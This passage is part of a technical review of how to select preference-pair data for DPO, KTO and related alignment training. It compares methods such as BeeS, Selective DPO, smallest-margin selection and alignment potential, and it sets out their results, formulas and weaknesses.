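$$\ell_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\sigma(z_0-\beta r) & \text{if desirable}\\ \sigma(\beta r-z_0) & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

KTO's baseline $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference model on average, and it replaces the other response in the comparison. If we treat $z_0$ as a constant, a step on a desirable response moves the model in the same direction as fine-tuning on that response, and a step on an undesirable response moves it in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning scores therefore fit KTO much better than they fit DPO. Adapting LESS, for example, would require little more than adding a minus sign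 for undesirable responses.

KTO also weights examples differently from DPO. Its gradient contains the factor $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$ with $u=\beta r-z_0$, which is 0.25 at $u=0$ and falls to about 0.1 at both 2 and −2. DPO's weight at a reward margin of −2 is 0.88. KTO therefore gives little weight to examples on which the model strongly contradicts the label. This protects against wrong labels, so filtering out label errors probably helps KTO less, but it may also reduce what the model learns from hard examples.

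Requiring pairs can waste a lot of selected data. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, the Mistral model generated four responses to each of 13,559 prompts, and a panel of evaluators kept 951 desirable and 920 undesirable ones. DPO can only use a response if another with the opposite label was kept for the same prompt. Only 614 prompts had both kinds, and they yielded 742 pairs in all possible combinations, with some responses appearing in more than one pair. Those pairs can contain at most 1,356 different responses, so DPO could not use at least 515 of the 1,871 that the panel kept.

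KTO used all 1,871 responses and scored 7.50 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that GPT-4o grades out of ten. DPO on the 742 pairs scored 7.35, slightly below the model's score of 7.41 before training. KTO also had more responses to learn from, so the comparison does not show that unpaired training is better in itself.

Researchers can also split existing preference pairs into single responses. The KTO baseline in the same study used 20,000 labelled responses, split from 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and scored only 7.25. Splitting turns a relative judgement into an absolute one, so the better of two wrong responses is labelled "desirable" and the worse of two excellent ones "undesirable". Selection for KTO should therefore check the quality of each response, whereas DPO depends more on the difference between the two responses.

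### Tests with DPO

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest test of methods that score only the chosen response. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5% of the helpfulness or harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a little over 2,000 pairs. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose after training.

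| Selection | Helpfulness, Llama | Helpfulness, Qwen | Harmlessness, Llama | Harmlessness, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.2 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| DSIR | 1.8 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| TSDS | 2.9 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| LESS | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| NICE | 3.4 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Three methods built for pairs | 4.4 to 5.6 | 2.9 to 3.5 | 9.4 to 10.5 | 5.4 to 8.9 |
| All pairs | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 8.1 |

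The four fine-tuning methods beat random selection in only 4 of 16 comparisons, three of them on harmlessness with Qwen. The methods designed for preference pairs, including BeeS from Deng and colleagues, beat random selection in every comparison. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because each test set has about 2,300 pairs, which gives every accuracy a standard error of around one point, and the paper reports no repeated runs. But the gap on harmlessness with Llama is too large to explain by chance.

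The fine-tuning methods may have had the wrong target in this experiment, but that alone does not explain the result, and the loss of the contrast between responses remains a likely cause. Kim and colleagues set aside part of their general-ability benchmarks as validation data for the methods that need it. If LESS was therefore selecting data that resembles mathematics or coding problems, it was unlikely to pick pairs that teach harmlessness, but it should at least have preserved those general abilities. Yet LESS lowered the general benchmark scores more than random selection did in all four settings. In the helpfulness setting with Llama, for instance, scores fell by 4.7 points with LESS and 2.1 with random selection.

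Deng and colleagues instead subtracted the rejected response's IFD score from the chosen one's, using a version of IFD based on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. After removing extreme outliers, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs whose differences were either the most positive, near zero or the most negative. They used GPT-4 to judge the results.

| Training pairs | Win rate on TL;DR (%) | Win rate on HH-RLHF (%) | Win rate on UltraFeedback (%) |
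|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Most positive | 1.75 | 11.25 | 72.05 |
| Near zero | 41.25 | 90.00 | 83.60 |
| Most negative | 55.25 | 64.50 | 54.53 |
| All pairs | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

The fine-tuning rule of keeping high scores fails here on every dataset. A plausible reason is that a large positive difference means the prompt helps the model predict the rejected response much more than the chosen one. In TL;DR, the chosen summary may be less related to the post than the rejected one, in which case DPO would train the model to ignore more of what people asked. Keeping low scores isn't reliable either, since it gave the best of the three subsets on TL;DR but the worst on UltraFeedback.

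Pairs with IFD differences near zero were the most reliable, but this is weak evidence that IFD can find valuable pairs. Most pairs in these datasets have differences close to zero, so the near-zero subset is much like a random sample without the extremes. Deng and colleagues repeated the near-zero selection with 6,000 pairs and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and the change in length-controlled win rate relative to random selection ranged from −0.5 to +5.5 points. Removing extreme pairs may account for much of that gain.

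The results of selecting for diversity depend on the data and on what one trains. Qi and colleagues used ZIP and DiverseEvol to select 10% of each of four datasets, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. Averaged over the datasets, the length-controlled win rate was almost the same with ZIP as with random selection, and 0.7 points lower with DiverseEvol. DiverseEvol did worst on Skywork, with 17.8% against 19.6% for random selection.

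Both methods did better when Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the selected pairs. Across the four datasets, ZIP raised RewardBench accuracy over random selection by 0.9 to 2.7 points, and DiverseEvol raised it by 0.5 to 1.7. This may be because RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, so a reward model benefits from seeing many kinds of text. Qi and colleagues don't specify whether they scored the chosen response or the whole triplet, so it is hard to tell how much the methods could use the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

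Diversity also helped in safety experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who pooled five preference datasets with 259,000 pairs and trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Their robustness score is the share of attacks that fail to make the model produce harmful answers. With 10,000 pairs and the larger model, random selection scored 81%, while sampling from clusters of similar examples scored 91%. Laser, a fine-tuning method that samples from separate groups of data, scored 90%. Both also beat random selection with 30,000 pairs and with the smaller model. DEITA, the method from *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* that combines complexity, quality and diversity, scored close to random selection.

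The advantage was less clear with an 8-billion-parameter model and a form of training that updates few parameters. Compared with random selection, clustering lowered the rate of successful attacks from 7% to 5.5% on one benchmark but raised it from 6.5% to 7.7% on another. DEITA did much worse than random selection on all four tests. Pooling may explain why diversity helped the smaller models, since a sample from a mixture of five datasets is more likely to be unbalanced than a sample from a single dataset.

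All of these tests come from papers that introduce a rival selection method, which may have been tuned more than the methods borrowed from fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues, for example, used validation data to choose the best settings for their own method, BALIGN. Extra tuning could explain why a new method beats the borrowed ones, but not why the borrowed ones so often fail to beat a random sample.

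### Which ideas transfer

Gradient similarity has the strongest theoretical case for transferring to preference pairs, provided that both the training and the validation gradients come from a preference loss. LESS performed poorly when applied to chosen responses alone, but this is little evidence about how it would perform with the pair loss. For KTO, the single-response version of the method is already close to what is needed.

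Quality scores can be adapted to preference pairs by taking the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores and selecting pairs by that margin. Ranking pairs by IFD does not work well, whether high or low scores are preferred. The IFD cut-off at 1 could still flag, with little compute, chosen responses that have little to do with their prompt, but none of these studies tested it separately on preference pairs.

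Diversity is more useful as a second criterion than as the only one. It can limit repeated prompts, responses and kinds of difference in the selected set, especially when the pairs come from several datasets. But it doesn't measure whether labels are correct, so selection needs another score to decide which pairs are worth including. Distribution matching has a similar weakness. It can find prompts from the right domain, such as medical questions, but the wording of a chosen response is a poor guide to what the model will learn from the pair.

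## Keeping the pairs with a clear preference

A selection method built for preference pairs can score the preference itself instead of the texts. Two such methods from 2025 are BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection), which Deng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, and Selective DPO, which Gao and colleagues presented at ICML. Both keep the pairs in which the chosen response is most clearly better than the rejected one. Deng and colleagues write about large margins and Gao and colleagues about easy examples, but both rely on the implicit margin, so the two methods largely avoid the same pairs.

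### How BeeS selects pairs

BeeS scores pairs with two models. A small Llama model that Deng and colleagues trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs supplies an implicit margin for every pair in the dataset. Skywork-Reward, a ready-made reward model with 8 billion parameters, supplies the external margin.

The margins have different scales, so BeeS converts each margin $m_i$ to a number between 0 and 1:

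$$p_i=\frac{\min(\max(m_i,L),\,U)-L}{U-L}$$

The lower limit $L$ is −2 for both margins, and any pair at or below it gets 0. The upper limit $U$ lies near the top of the observed margins, with few pairs above it, so that a handful of outliers cannot push all the other values toward zero. BeeS then treats the two numbers as probabilities that the label is right and combines them by Bayes' rule:

$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

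| Value from one margin | Value from the other | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The last step is to keep as many of the pairs with the highest $P$ as one wants to train on, excluding any with a negative margin.

Deng and colleagues describe this as a strict rule that gives low priority to any pair with a low margin from either source. That is true near zero, where a value from one source can be enough to rule out a pair. Elsewhere, a very high value from one source can outweigh a low value from the other, so 0.98 and 0.3 score higher than two values of 0.7. A value of 0.5 leaves the other value unchanged. If $U$ were 10, a margin of 0 would become 0.17, and only margins above 4 would raise a pair's combined value.

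These values are only rough stand-ins for probabilities. Estimating how often labels are right at a given margin requires pairs whose correct labels are known, which preference datasets rarely have, so Deng and colleagues use a linear function of the margin instead. The formula also assumes that the two margins are independent once we know whether the label is right, and that every label starts with even odds of being right. The second assumption doesn't affect the ranking, because different starting odds would multiply every pair's odds by the same factor.

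### Label noise and parameter shrinkage

Deng and colleagues justify large margins with a theoretical argument about noisy labels. They assume the true reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\langle\phi(x,y),\omega^*\rangle$, where $\phi$ turns a prompt and response into a list of features and $\omega^*$ holds the correct weight for each feature. The true difference in reward between the two responses is $m$. The labeller sees $m+\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a random error that averages zero, and prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(m+\zeta)$.

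The logistic function flattens as its input rises above zero, so an error that lowers a positive margin reduces the probability of a correct label more than an equal error in the other direction raises it. For example, a true margin of 2 should produce the correct label 88% of the time. If the error is +1.5 or −1.5 with equal chance, the probability is either 97% or 62%, which averages to 80%. A model fitted to such labels would infer a margin of about 1.4 instead of 2. Across the whole dataset, noise therefore pulls the learned weights toward zero, which Deng and colleagues call parameter shrinkage. When the errors are enormous, the labels are essentially random, and weights of zero fit them about as well as any others.

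Selecting pairs with large observed margins tends to increase the learned weights, for two reasons. Fewer of the labels are wrong, because errors are less likely to reverse a large margin. The selected preferences also look clearer than they are, because a pair with a large observed margin is more likely than average to contain an error that increased the margin.

Deng and colleagues assume that errors are small compared with the true margin, which keeps $m+\zeta$ in the region where the logistic function is concave. This assumption is stricter than necessary, because errors symmetric around zero cause shrinkage at any size. More seriously, they don't calculate whether the inflation is smaller than, equal to or larger than the shrinkage. They do point out that training needs regularisation or early stopping if the selected pairs are all consistent with one another, because larger weights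 then always lower the loss.

Shrinkage is also a weak reason to discard data if it affects all margins equally. DPO's optimal model depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ would undo uniform shrinkage without dropping any pairs. Selection is more useful if the noise is concentrated in some pairs, or if wrong labels in a finite dataset do harm that the theory's averages don't capture. It is reasonable to assume that some labels are wrong, because the reward model used by Djuhera and colleagues often disagreed with the recorded preferences, though some of those disagreements must be the reward model's errors.

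### How Selective DPO selects pairs

Gao and colleagues start from the order in which a model learns preference pairs. They define a pair's learned step as the training step after which its implicit margin stays above 0.4. They measure it only on held-out pairs, because otherwise it would depend on when the pair appeared in training. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, the value used in their alignment runs, a margin of 0.4 means the chosen response has gained 40 more units of log-probability than the rejected one.

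Computing learned steps requires testing the model after every update, so Selective DPO uses a cheaper substitute, the validation loss. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the dataset into two random halves and train a separate copy of the starting model on each with DPO. Do this three times with different splits, which gives six scorers.
2. Compute the DPO loss of every pair under the three scorers that did not train on it, and average the results.
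3. Keep the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, and train the target model on them from the easiest to the hardest.

The share of pairs to keep is adjustable and is set to 50% for UltraFeedback. Across four models, the average validation loss and the average learned step had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93, so ranking pairs by validation loss instead of learned step changes their order little.

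With $\hat m$ for a held-out pair's implicit margin under one scorer, the validation loss is

$$\text{VL}=-\log\sigma(\hat m)=\log\big(1+e^{-\hat m}\big),\qquad \frac{d\,\text{VL}}{d\hat m}=-\sigma(-\hat m)<0$$

The loss falls as the implicit margin rises, so with a single scorer, keeping the pairs with the lowest losses is the same as keeping those with the largest margins.

Averaging the loss over three scorers mildly penalizes disagreement. If all three give a pair a margin of 1, its average loss is 0.31. If they give 4, 1 and −2, the average margin is still 1, but the average loss is 0.82, higher than the 0.69 of a pair with no margin. The same amount of disagreement raises a pair's average loss most when its margins lie around zero, where the loss curve bends most sharply.

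The remaining differences are practical. BeeS adds a reward model, uses only one small implicit scorer and usually keeps a tenth of the data. Selective DPO has no external scorer and keeps about half, so it trains on many moderately clear pairs that BeeS drops. Gao and colleagues also used 3-billion-parameter scorers to rank data for a 7-billion-parameter model. This helped, but slightly less than using 7-billion-parameter scorers.

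### Whether difficult pairs are mislabelled or too hard

Deng and colleagues attribute the harm from unclear pairs to noise. Gao and colleagues argue that such pairs are often correctly labelled but beyond the model's capacity, and they ran a series of tests to support this.

They first checked that difficulty is a stable property. They trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters ten times each, on different random subsets, and recorded when each model learned each of 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across all 40 runs.

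Next, Gao and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset, presenting the pairs in three ways: all in random order, all from easiest to hardest, and only the easy pairs in random order. When the pairs ran from easy to hard, performance rose, then declined once training reached the difficult pairs. Training on the easy pairs alone worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs. They repeated these runs with three random seeds and used a reward model to judge them.

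To test whether wrong labels caused the decline, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k and retrained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but the decline remained. Changing the learning rate did not help. Mixing random pairs into every batch did not help either, which counts against the idea that the model was forgetting the easy data.

The label test is weaker than it looks, because swapping all the labels helps only when more than half of them are wrong. If a share $q$ is wrong before the swap, a share $1-q$ is wrong after it. The result therefore rules out that most of the hardest 40% of pairs are mislabelled, but a third of them could still be. In a more selective test on UltraFeedback, swapping only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's ranking raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. That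 suggests correcting labels is not enough, at least when a reward model is used to identify the wrong ones.

Examples from Argilla-7k suggest that both explanations are partly right. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is written in the voice of an excited toddler. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where the Mistral model's performance began to decline, the labels look correct but the tasks are harder, such as adding two very long numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the three hardest pairs, one prompt gives a short text about World Cup tickets and asks whether a further sentence follows from it. The chosen response is written in much the same childish voice, and the rejected one is "Yes." Gao and colleagues call the hardest examples "likely mislabeled".

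The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models on Argilla-7k, from the easiest pairs to the hardest, and fitted a parabola to the win rate against the share of data used. The win rate peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. A larger model should not benefit from wrong labels, so the larger models probably learned something useful from at least some of the extra pairs. But the peaks are estimates from fitted curves, for one model family and one small dataset, and using more data also meant training for longer.

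Deng and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. When they trained models on the pairs with the most negative margins, the training loss fell as fast as it did on the pairs with the most positive margins. It stayed high only for pairs with margins near zero. If strongly negative pairs were too hard for the model, we would expect it to learn them slowly. This doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, because fitting a pair in training is easier than predicting it unseen, but it suggests that many of the "hardest" pairs contradict the preferences in the rest of the data.

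### Results for BeeS

Deng and colleagues tested BeeS by using it to select 10% of the preference pairs for training two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. They had fine-tuned one themselves from a base model, and the other was Meta's instruction-tuned version. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, base | Llama-UltraFeedback, instruct |
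|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Largest external margins | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

BeeS beat random selection by 5 to 10 points and training on the full data by 1.4 to 4.1 points (close to 4 each time in raw win rate). Its lead over the better of the two single margins was only 0.2 to 1.3 points, which could easily be chance, since the comparison used 805 prompts and Deng and colleagues did not repeat their runs. But the better margin was the implicit one on UltraFeedback and the external one on Llama-UltraFeedback, so combining them reduces the risk for someone who doesn't know in advance which to trust.

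The safeguard helped much more in the smaller tests that Deng and colleagues also used for IFD, with 2,000 pairs and a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training pairs | Win rate on TL;DR (%) | Win rate on HH-RLHF (%) | Win rate on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest external margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
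| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Most negative external margins | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |

On TL;DR, training on the pairs with the largest implicit margins worked less well than training on random pairs, but selecting pairs by both implicit and external margins gave the best result by far. Pairs with strongly negative margins gave poor results in every setting, so avoiding them is the safest part of the advice.

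The selection also transferred to other models. Deng and colleagues trained three more instruction-tuned models on a tenth of the data, chosen by BeeS. Compared with training on all the data, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.0% to 26.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 39.7% to 46.2% for a Qwen model of the same size. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it rose only from 50.0% to 50.2%, though the raw win rate rose by 2.9 points. A smaller gain for a larger model would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models can use more of the difficult data, but a single model is weak evidence.

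In iterative DPO, the model generates new responses in each round, a reward model picks the best and worst for each prompt, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each and compared training on all the pairs with training on the 5,000 that BeeS selected. The base model was slightly worse with BeeS after the first round, but by the third its win rate and length-controlled win rate were both about 3 points higher. For the instruction-tuned model, BeeS raised one of these rates by 4.0 points and the other by 1.9, but the paper's introduction and results table label them in opposite ways. The answers were somewhat shorter with BeeS, so longer answers don't explain the gains.

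Each discarded pair already consisted of the best and worst of several responses. Deng and colleagues found that the scores from a second reward model of similar quality often showed no clear preference in such pairs. The pair with the widest gap for a given prompt can still be a near tie, for instance if all the responses are poor.

### The effect of a smaller beta

A lower $\beta$ lets a model learn more from a small selected set. If the chosen response has gained 30 more units of log-probability than the rejected one, the implicit margin at $\beta=0.1$ is 3, and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.05. At $\beta=0.01$ the margin is 0.3 and the weight is still 0.43, so the pair counts almost as much as it did at the start. With this setting, Deng and colleagues found that 3,000 pairs selected by BeeS from Llama-UltraFeedback did about as well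 as all 60,000.

The same freedom caused the chaotic outputs at $\beta=0.01$ on pairs selected by a single margin. In the Mistral run, the average log-probability fell from −400 to −1,400 for the chosen responses and from −600 to −4,600 for the rejected ones. The margin grew enormously, which is what the loss optimizes for, but the model also became less likely to produce the good answers. A lower learning rate, or stopping after one epoch, prevented the breakdown.

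### Results for Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues report that Selective DPO raises the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 points over DPO. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral 7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3 8B. The length-controlled gains were smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points, and they acknowledge that the method tends to favor longer responses.

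The length problem looks worse in a later rerun by Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge. For the same kind of Llama model, Selective DPO again had a much higher raw win rate than DPO, 30.4% against 16.8%, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower, 8.9% against 9.4%. On Mistral, it gained less than a point in raw win rate and lost more than a point in length-controlled win rate. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, its length-controlled win rate was 3.3%, against 19.5% for DPO.

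A collapse of that size looks more like a failed training run than an effect of the selected data, and Pang and colleagues were promoting their own method. Still, the rerun leaves it unclear how much of the original gain came from better answers rather than longer ones. Their other results support keeping clear pairs when the loss is DPO. When they trained a Llama model on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with a large, medium or small gap in ratings, the win rate was highest with large gaps and lowest with small ones.

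### When a clear margin misleads

Both methods assume that a large margin reflects a clear difference in quality. If implicit and external margins both measured this difference well, they would be strongly correlated, but Deng and colleagues found a correlation as weak on their other datasets as on UltraFeedback. Implicit margins from 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models agreed closely, but those models come from the same family and may share biases. Gao and colleagues likewise found that neither a reward model's margins nor GPT-4's varied much with validation loss, so an outside judge often doesn't consider a pair clear even when it is easy for the model.

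External margins are least reliable on data unlike what the reward model was trained on. On HH-RLHF, the pairs with the largest Skywork margins gave a slightly lower win rate than random pairs, although Skywork does very well on RewardBench. External margins spanned only 12.5 points there, compared with 65 on UltraFeedback, so the reward model was much worse at telling good pairs from bad ones. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) compared the external margin with preference variance, which measures how much preferences differ among the responses to a prompt. Selecting by external margin did worse on HH-RLHF and WebGPT, another preference dataset, and the gap was largest when the reward model had only 1 billion parameters. Before using external margins on a new dataset, it makes sense to check the reward model against a few hundred trusted labels.

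Selecting pairs by large implicit margins risks keeping only preferences the scoring model has already learned. A scorer that ranks an unseen pair correctly must have learned to do so from other pairs or from earlier training. The target model starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so it can still learn from this one, but it would probably learn the same thing from many others. A subset of the clearest pairs may therefore teach a few obvious lessons repeatedly, such as not answering in a toddler's voice.

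Zhang and colleagues observed something similar when they studied how individual pairs influence validation data. Pairs with larger implicit margins tended to have more influence, with a correlation of about 0.67 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. But when they continued training on the most influential third of the pairs, the loss on held-out pairs fell at first and then rose. The model was widening the margins of a few pairs it already ranked correctly, while the margins of many others shrank. The researchers concluded that the middle third was the most useful. BeeS keeps an even smaller share of the pairs, though it selects by margin rather than influence, and its chat results show no such harm after two epochs.

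Removing difficult pairs may lower scores outside chat benchmarks. Many of the pairs that Selective DPO removes involve mathematics. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the Mistral model scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO, partly because it gave some correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%, so a modest change in the cut-off can greatly affect a skill that few easy pairs involve. The other three models also scored lower after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO, but by at most 6 points.

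Pairs dropped from DPO can still be used for SFT. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on most of UltraFeedback, then ran SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest rating gaps. This gave a higher length-controlled win rate than discarding those pairs or continuing with DPO on them. It makes sense when both responses are good, because the model learns little from comparing them but can still learn from imitating the chosen one. When both are bad, SFT would teach the model to imitate a bad response, so this approach requires checking the quality of the chosen response as well as the size of the gap.

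## Keeping hard or middling pairs, and why the studies conflict

Other researchers recommend pairs whose two responses a model scores about equally or even ranks in the opposite order from the label. Qi and colleagues keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, roughly the ones that BeeS and Selective DPO discard. Zhang and colleagues keep only the pairs in the middle of the scale. Each of these methods beat random selection in the paper that proposed it, so the results conflict as well as the recommendations.

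### Selecting the smallest implicit margins

Qi and colleagues score pairs with an existing aligned Llama model and its SFT checkpoint, so they don't need to train anything before the final run. They compute each pair's implicit margin and keep the tenth of the data with the lowest margins. They note in a footnote that they rank by the signed value, so a margin of −5 comes before a margin of 0.

The model being trained can be different from the one that scores the pairs. Tests of this used the SFT version of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained as a reward model. On the Skywork dataset, scoring the pairs, selecting a tenth of them and running DPO on that tenth took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on all the pairs.

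The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the chat models and RewardBench accuracy for the reward models, in per cent. RLHFlow is a set of about 100,000 pairs with synthetic labels.

| Dataset | Chat: smallest margins | Chat: random 10% | Chat: all pairs | Reward: smallest margins | Reward: random 10% | Reward: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
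| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins beat random selection in all eight comparisons. The gains for chat were only about one point, so any one of them could be due to chance. Before DPO, the Tulu model had a length-controlled win rate of 2.6%, so training on a random tenth of any dataset already gave most of the improvement.

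The reward models improved unevenly. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the model trained on the selected tenth of Skywork scored 61%, against 63% for the random tenth and 84% for all the pairs. The model trained on selected pairs from RLHFlow scored 70%, against 76% for random selection. If the selected pairs were valuable because they were difficult, we might have expected the largest gain in reasoning.

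### The gradient argument

Qi and colleagues justify their rule by the size of the gradient. With $G_w$ and $G_l$ again standing for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the gradient of the DPO loss has length

$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell\|=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\|G_w-G_l\|$$

Qi and colleagues argue that a model learns most from a pair when the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is largest, and they give its maximum as 0.5, at a margin of zero. But the weight keeps rising as the margin falls below zero, which is why pair C had a larger weight than pair B. They exclude negative margins from the argument because a negative margin suggests a reversed preference, yet their algorithm selects the most negative margins first.

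This probably affects most of the selected data. If a scorer disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, every pair in the lowest tenth has a negative margin. Disagreement that high is likely, because the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used disagreed with far more than 10% of the labels in most of their datasets. Qi and colleagues report how long their selected responses are and how much their selection overlaps with those of other methods, but not how many margins are negative.

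They also argue from uncertainty. The model's predicted probability for the label is $\sigma(m)$, and its entropy is highest at 50%. This too favors margins near zero, and it would support ranking by absolute value, which treats −2 and +2 alike.

Both arguments also have to hold for the target model, not just the scorer. The target starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so it initially gives every pair a weight of 0.5, whatever the scorer's margin is. The pairs differ at that point in $\|G_w-G_l\|$, which the argument leaves out. The scorer's margin could still predict which pairs will be difficult for the target later, but that depends on how similarly the two models learn.

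The researchers' own test of the selection ratio gives some reason to worry about the pairs with the most negative margins. They trained reward models on different shares of SHP, always starting with the lowest-margin pairs.

| Share of SHP kept | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8 |
| 10% | 70.6 |
| 15% | 71.1 |
| 20% | 70.8 |
| 30% | 69.8 |
| 50% | 69.9 |
| 100% | 70.1 |

A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the poor result at 5%, since that subset has about 19,000 pairs and 7,700 pairs from Skywork were enough to reach 75.9%. The most negative pairs in SHP may well include many wrong labels, which the next 5% of pairs then outweigh. The comparison doesn't include a random 5% subset, which would have helped to check this.

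In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give other reasons to prefer hard pairs. They have one model write questions with hints and another answer each question with and without the hint. The hinted answer becomes the chosen response, and they keep the half of the pairs in which the hint changed the model's predictions least. They argue that DPO learns finer improvements when the two answers are hard to tell apart, and that very different answers would pull the model too far from the reference. But they train the question writer to produce hints that change the answers a lot, so the "hard" half of their pool may not resemble the hard pairs in UltraFeedback.

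### Alignment potential

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) addresses the conflict between large and small margins. They look for pairs in which a reward model clearly distinguishes the two responses but the language model does not yet.

Their measure follows from the derivation of DPO. At the optimum, the implicit margin equals the external margin, so the distance between the two shows how far the model still has to go on a pair. With $m_{\text{ext}}$ for the external margin, the signed distance is

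$$M_+=m_{\text{ext}}-m$$

Ranking by this distance has a serious flaw when labels come from the reward model. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, and the language model had an implicit margin of −5.5. The distance was 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the rule would have ranked a labelling error among the most valuable pairs. Huang and colleagues therefore take absolute values and call the result alignment potential:

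$$M_{AP}=|m_{\text{ext}}|-|m|$$

The mislabelled pair now scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. When GPT-4 judged the top tenth of pairs under each formula, it agreed with the labels more often for the pairs chosen by alignment potential.

With this change, alignment potential no longer measures distance from the optimum when the two margins have opposite signs. A pair that the language model confidently ranks in the wrong order is far from the optimum but gets a low score. This protects against wrong labels, but it also discards correctly labelled pairs that the model confidently misranks.

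The implicit margin is zero before preference training, so the researchers also need a substitute for it. They use the implicit reward from SimPO, which is the per-token log-probability multiplied by $\beta$. The second term is then $\beta$ times the absolute value of the reference margin, so it does not measure whether the model can tell which response is better. Users have to tune $\beta$, because the ranking depends only on the external margin when $\beta$ is near zero and only on the reference margin when it is very large.

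Huang and colleagues prove that always training on the pair with the largest distance needs less than half as many steps as random sampling. The proof gives every response its own parameter and uses the exact probability of each preference. It therefore doesn't cover wrong labels or what a model can learn about one prompt from another, which are both central to the dispute.

The selection tests used Llama and Gemma models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, trained with SimPO on responses sampled from language models and labelled by a reward model. Keeping the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential raised length-controlled win rates by 2.5 and 6.2 points over random selection. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting only by large external margins or only by small reference margins also helped, but less.

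Zhang and colleagues later included alignment potential in their own comparison, using DPO and the AlpacaEval prompts. Compared with filtering by a reward model alone, adding the language model's own margin raised the win rate from 69.4% to 71.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but lowered it from 83.8% to 80.9% for a Llama model of the same size.

### Influence on held-out preferences

Zhang and colleagues start from a pair's effect on validation data, not its margin. They estimate this effect with an influence function, an older statistical method that predicts how a trained model would change if one example were left out of training.

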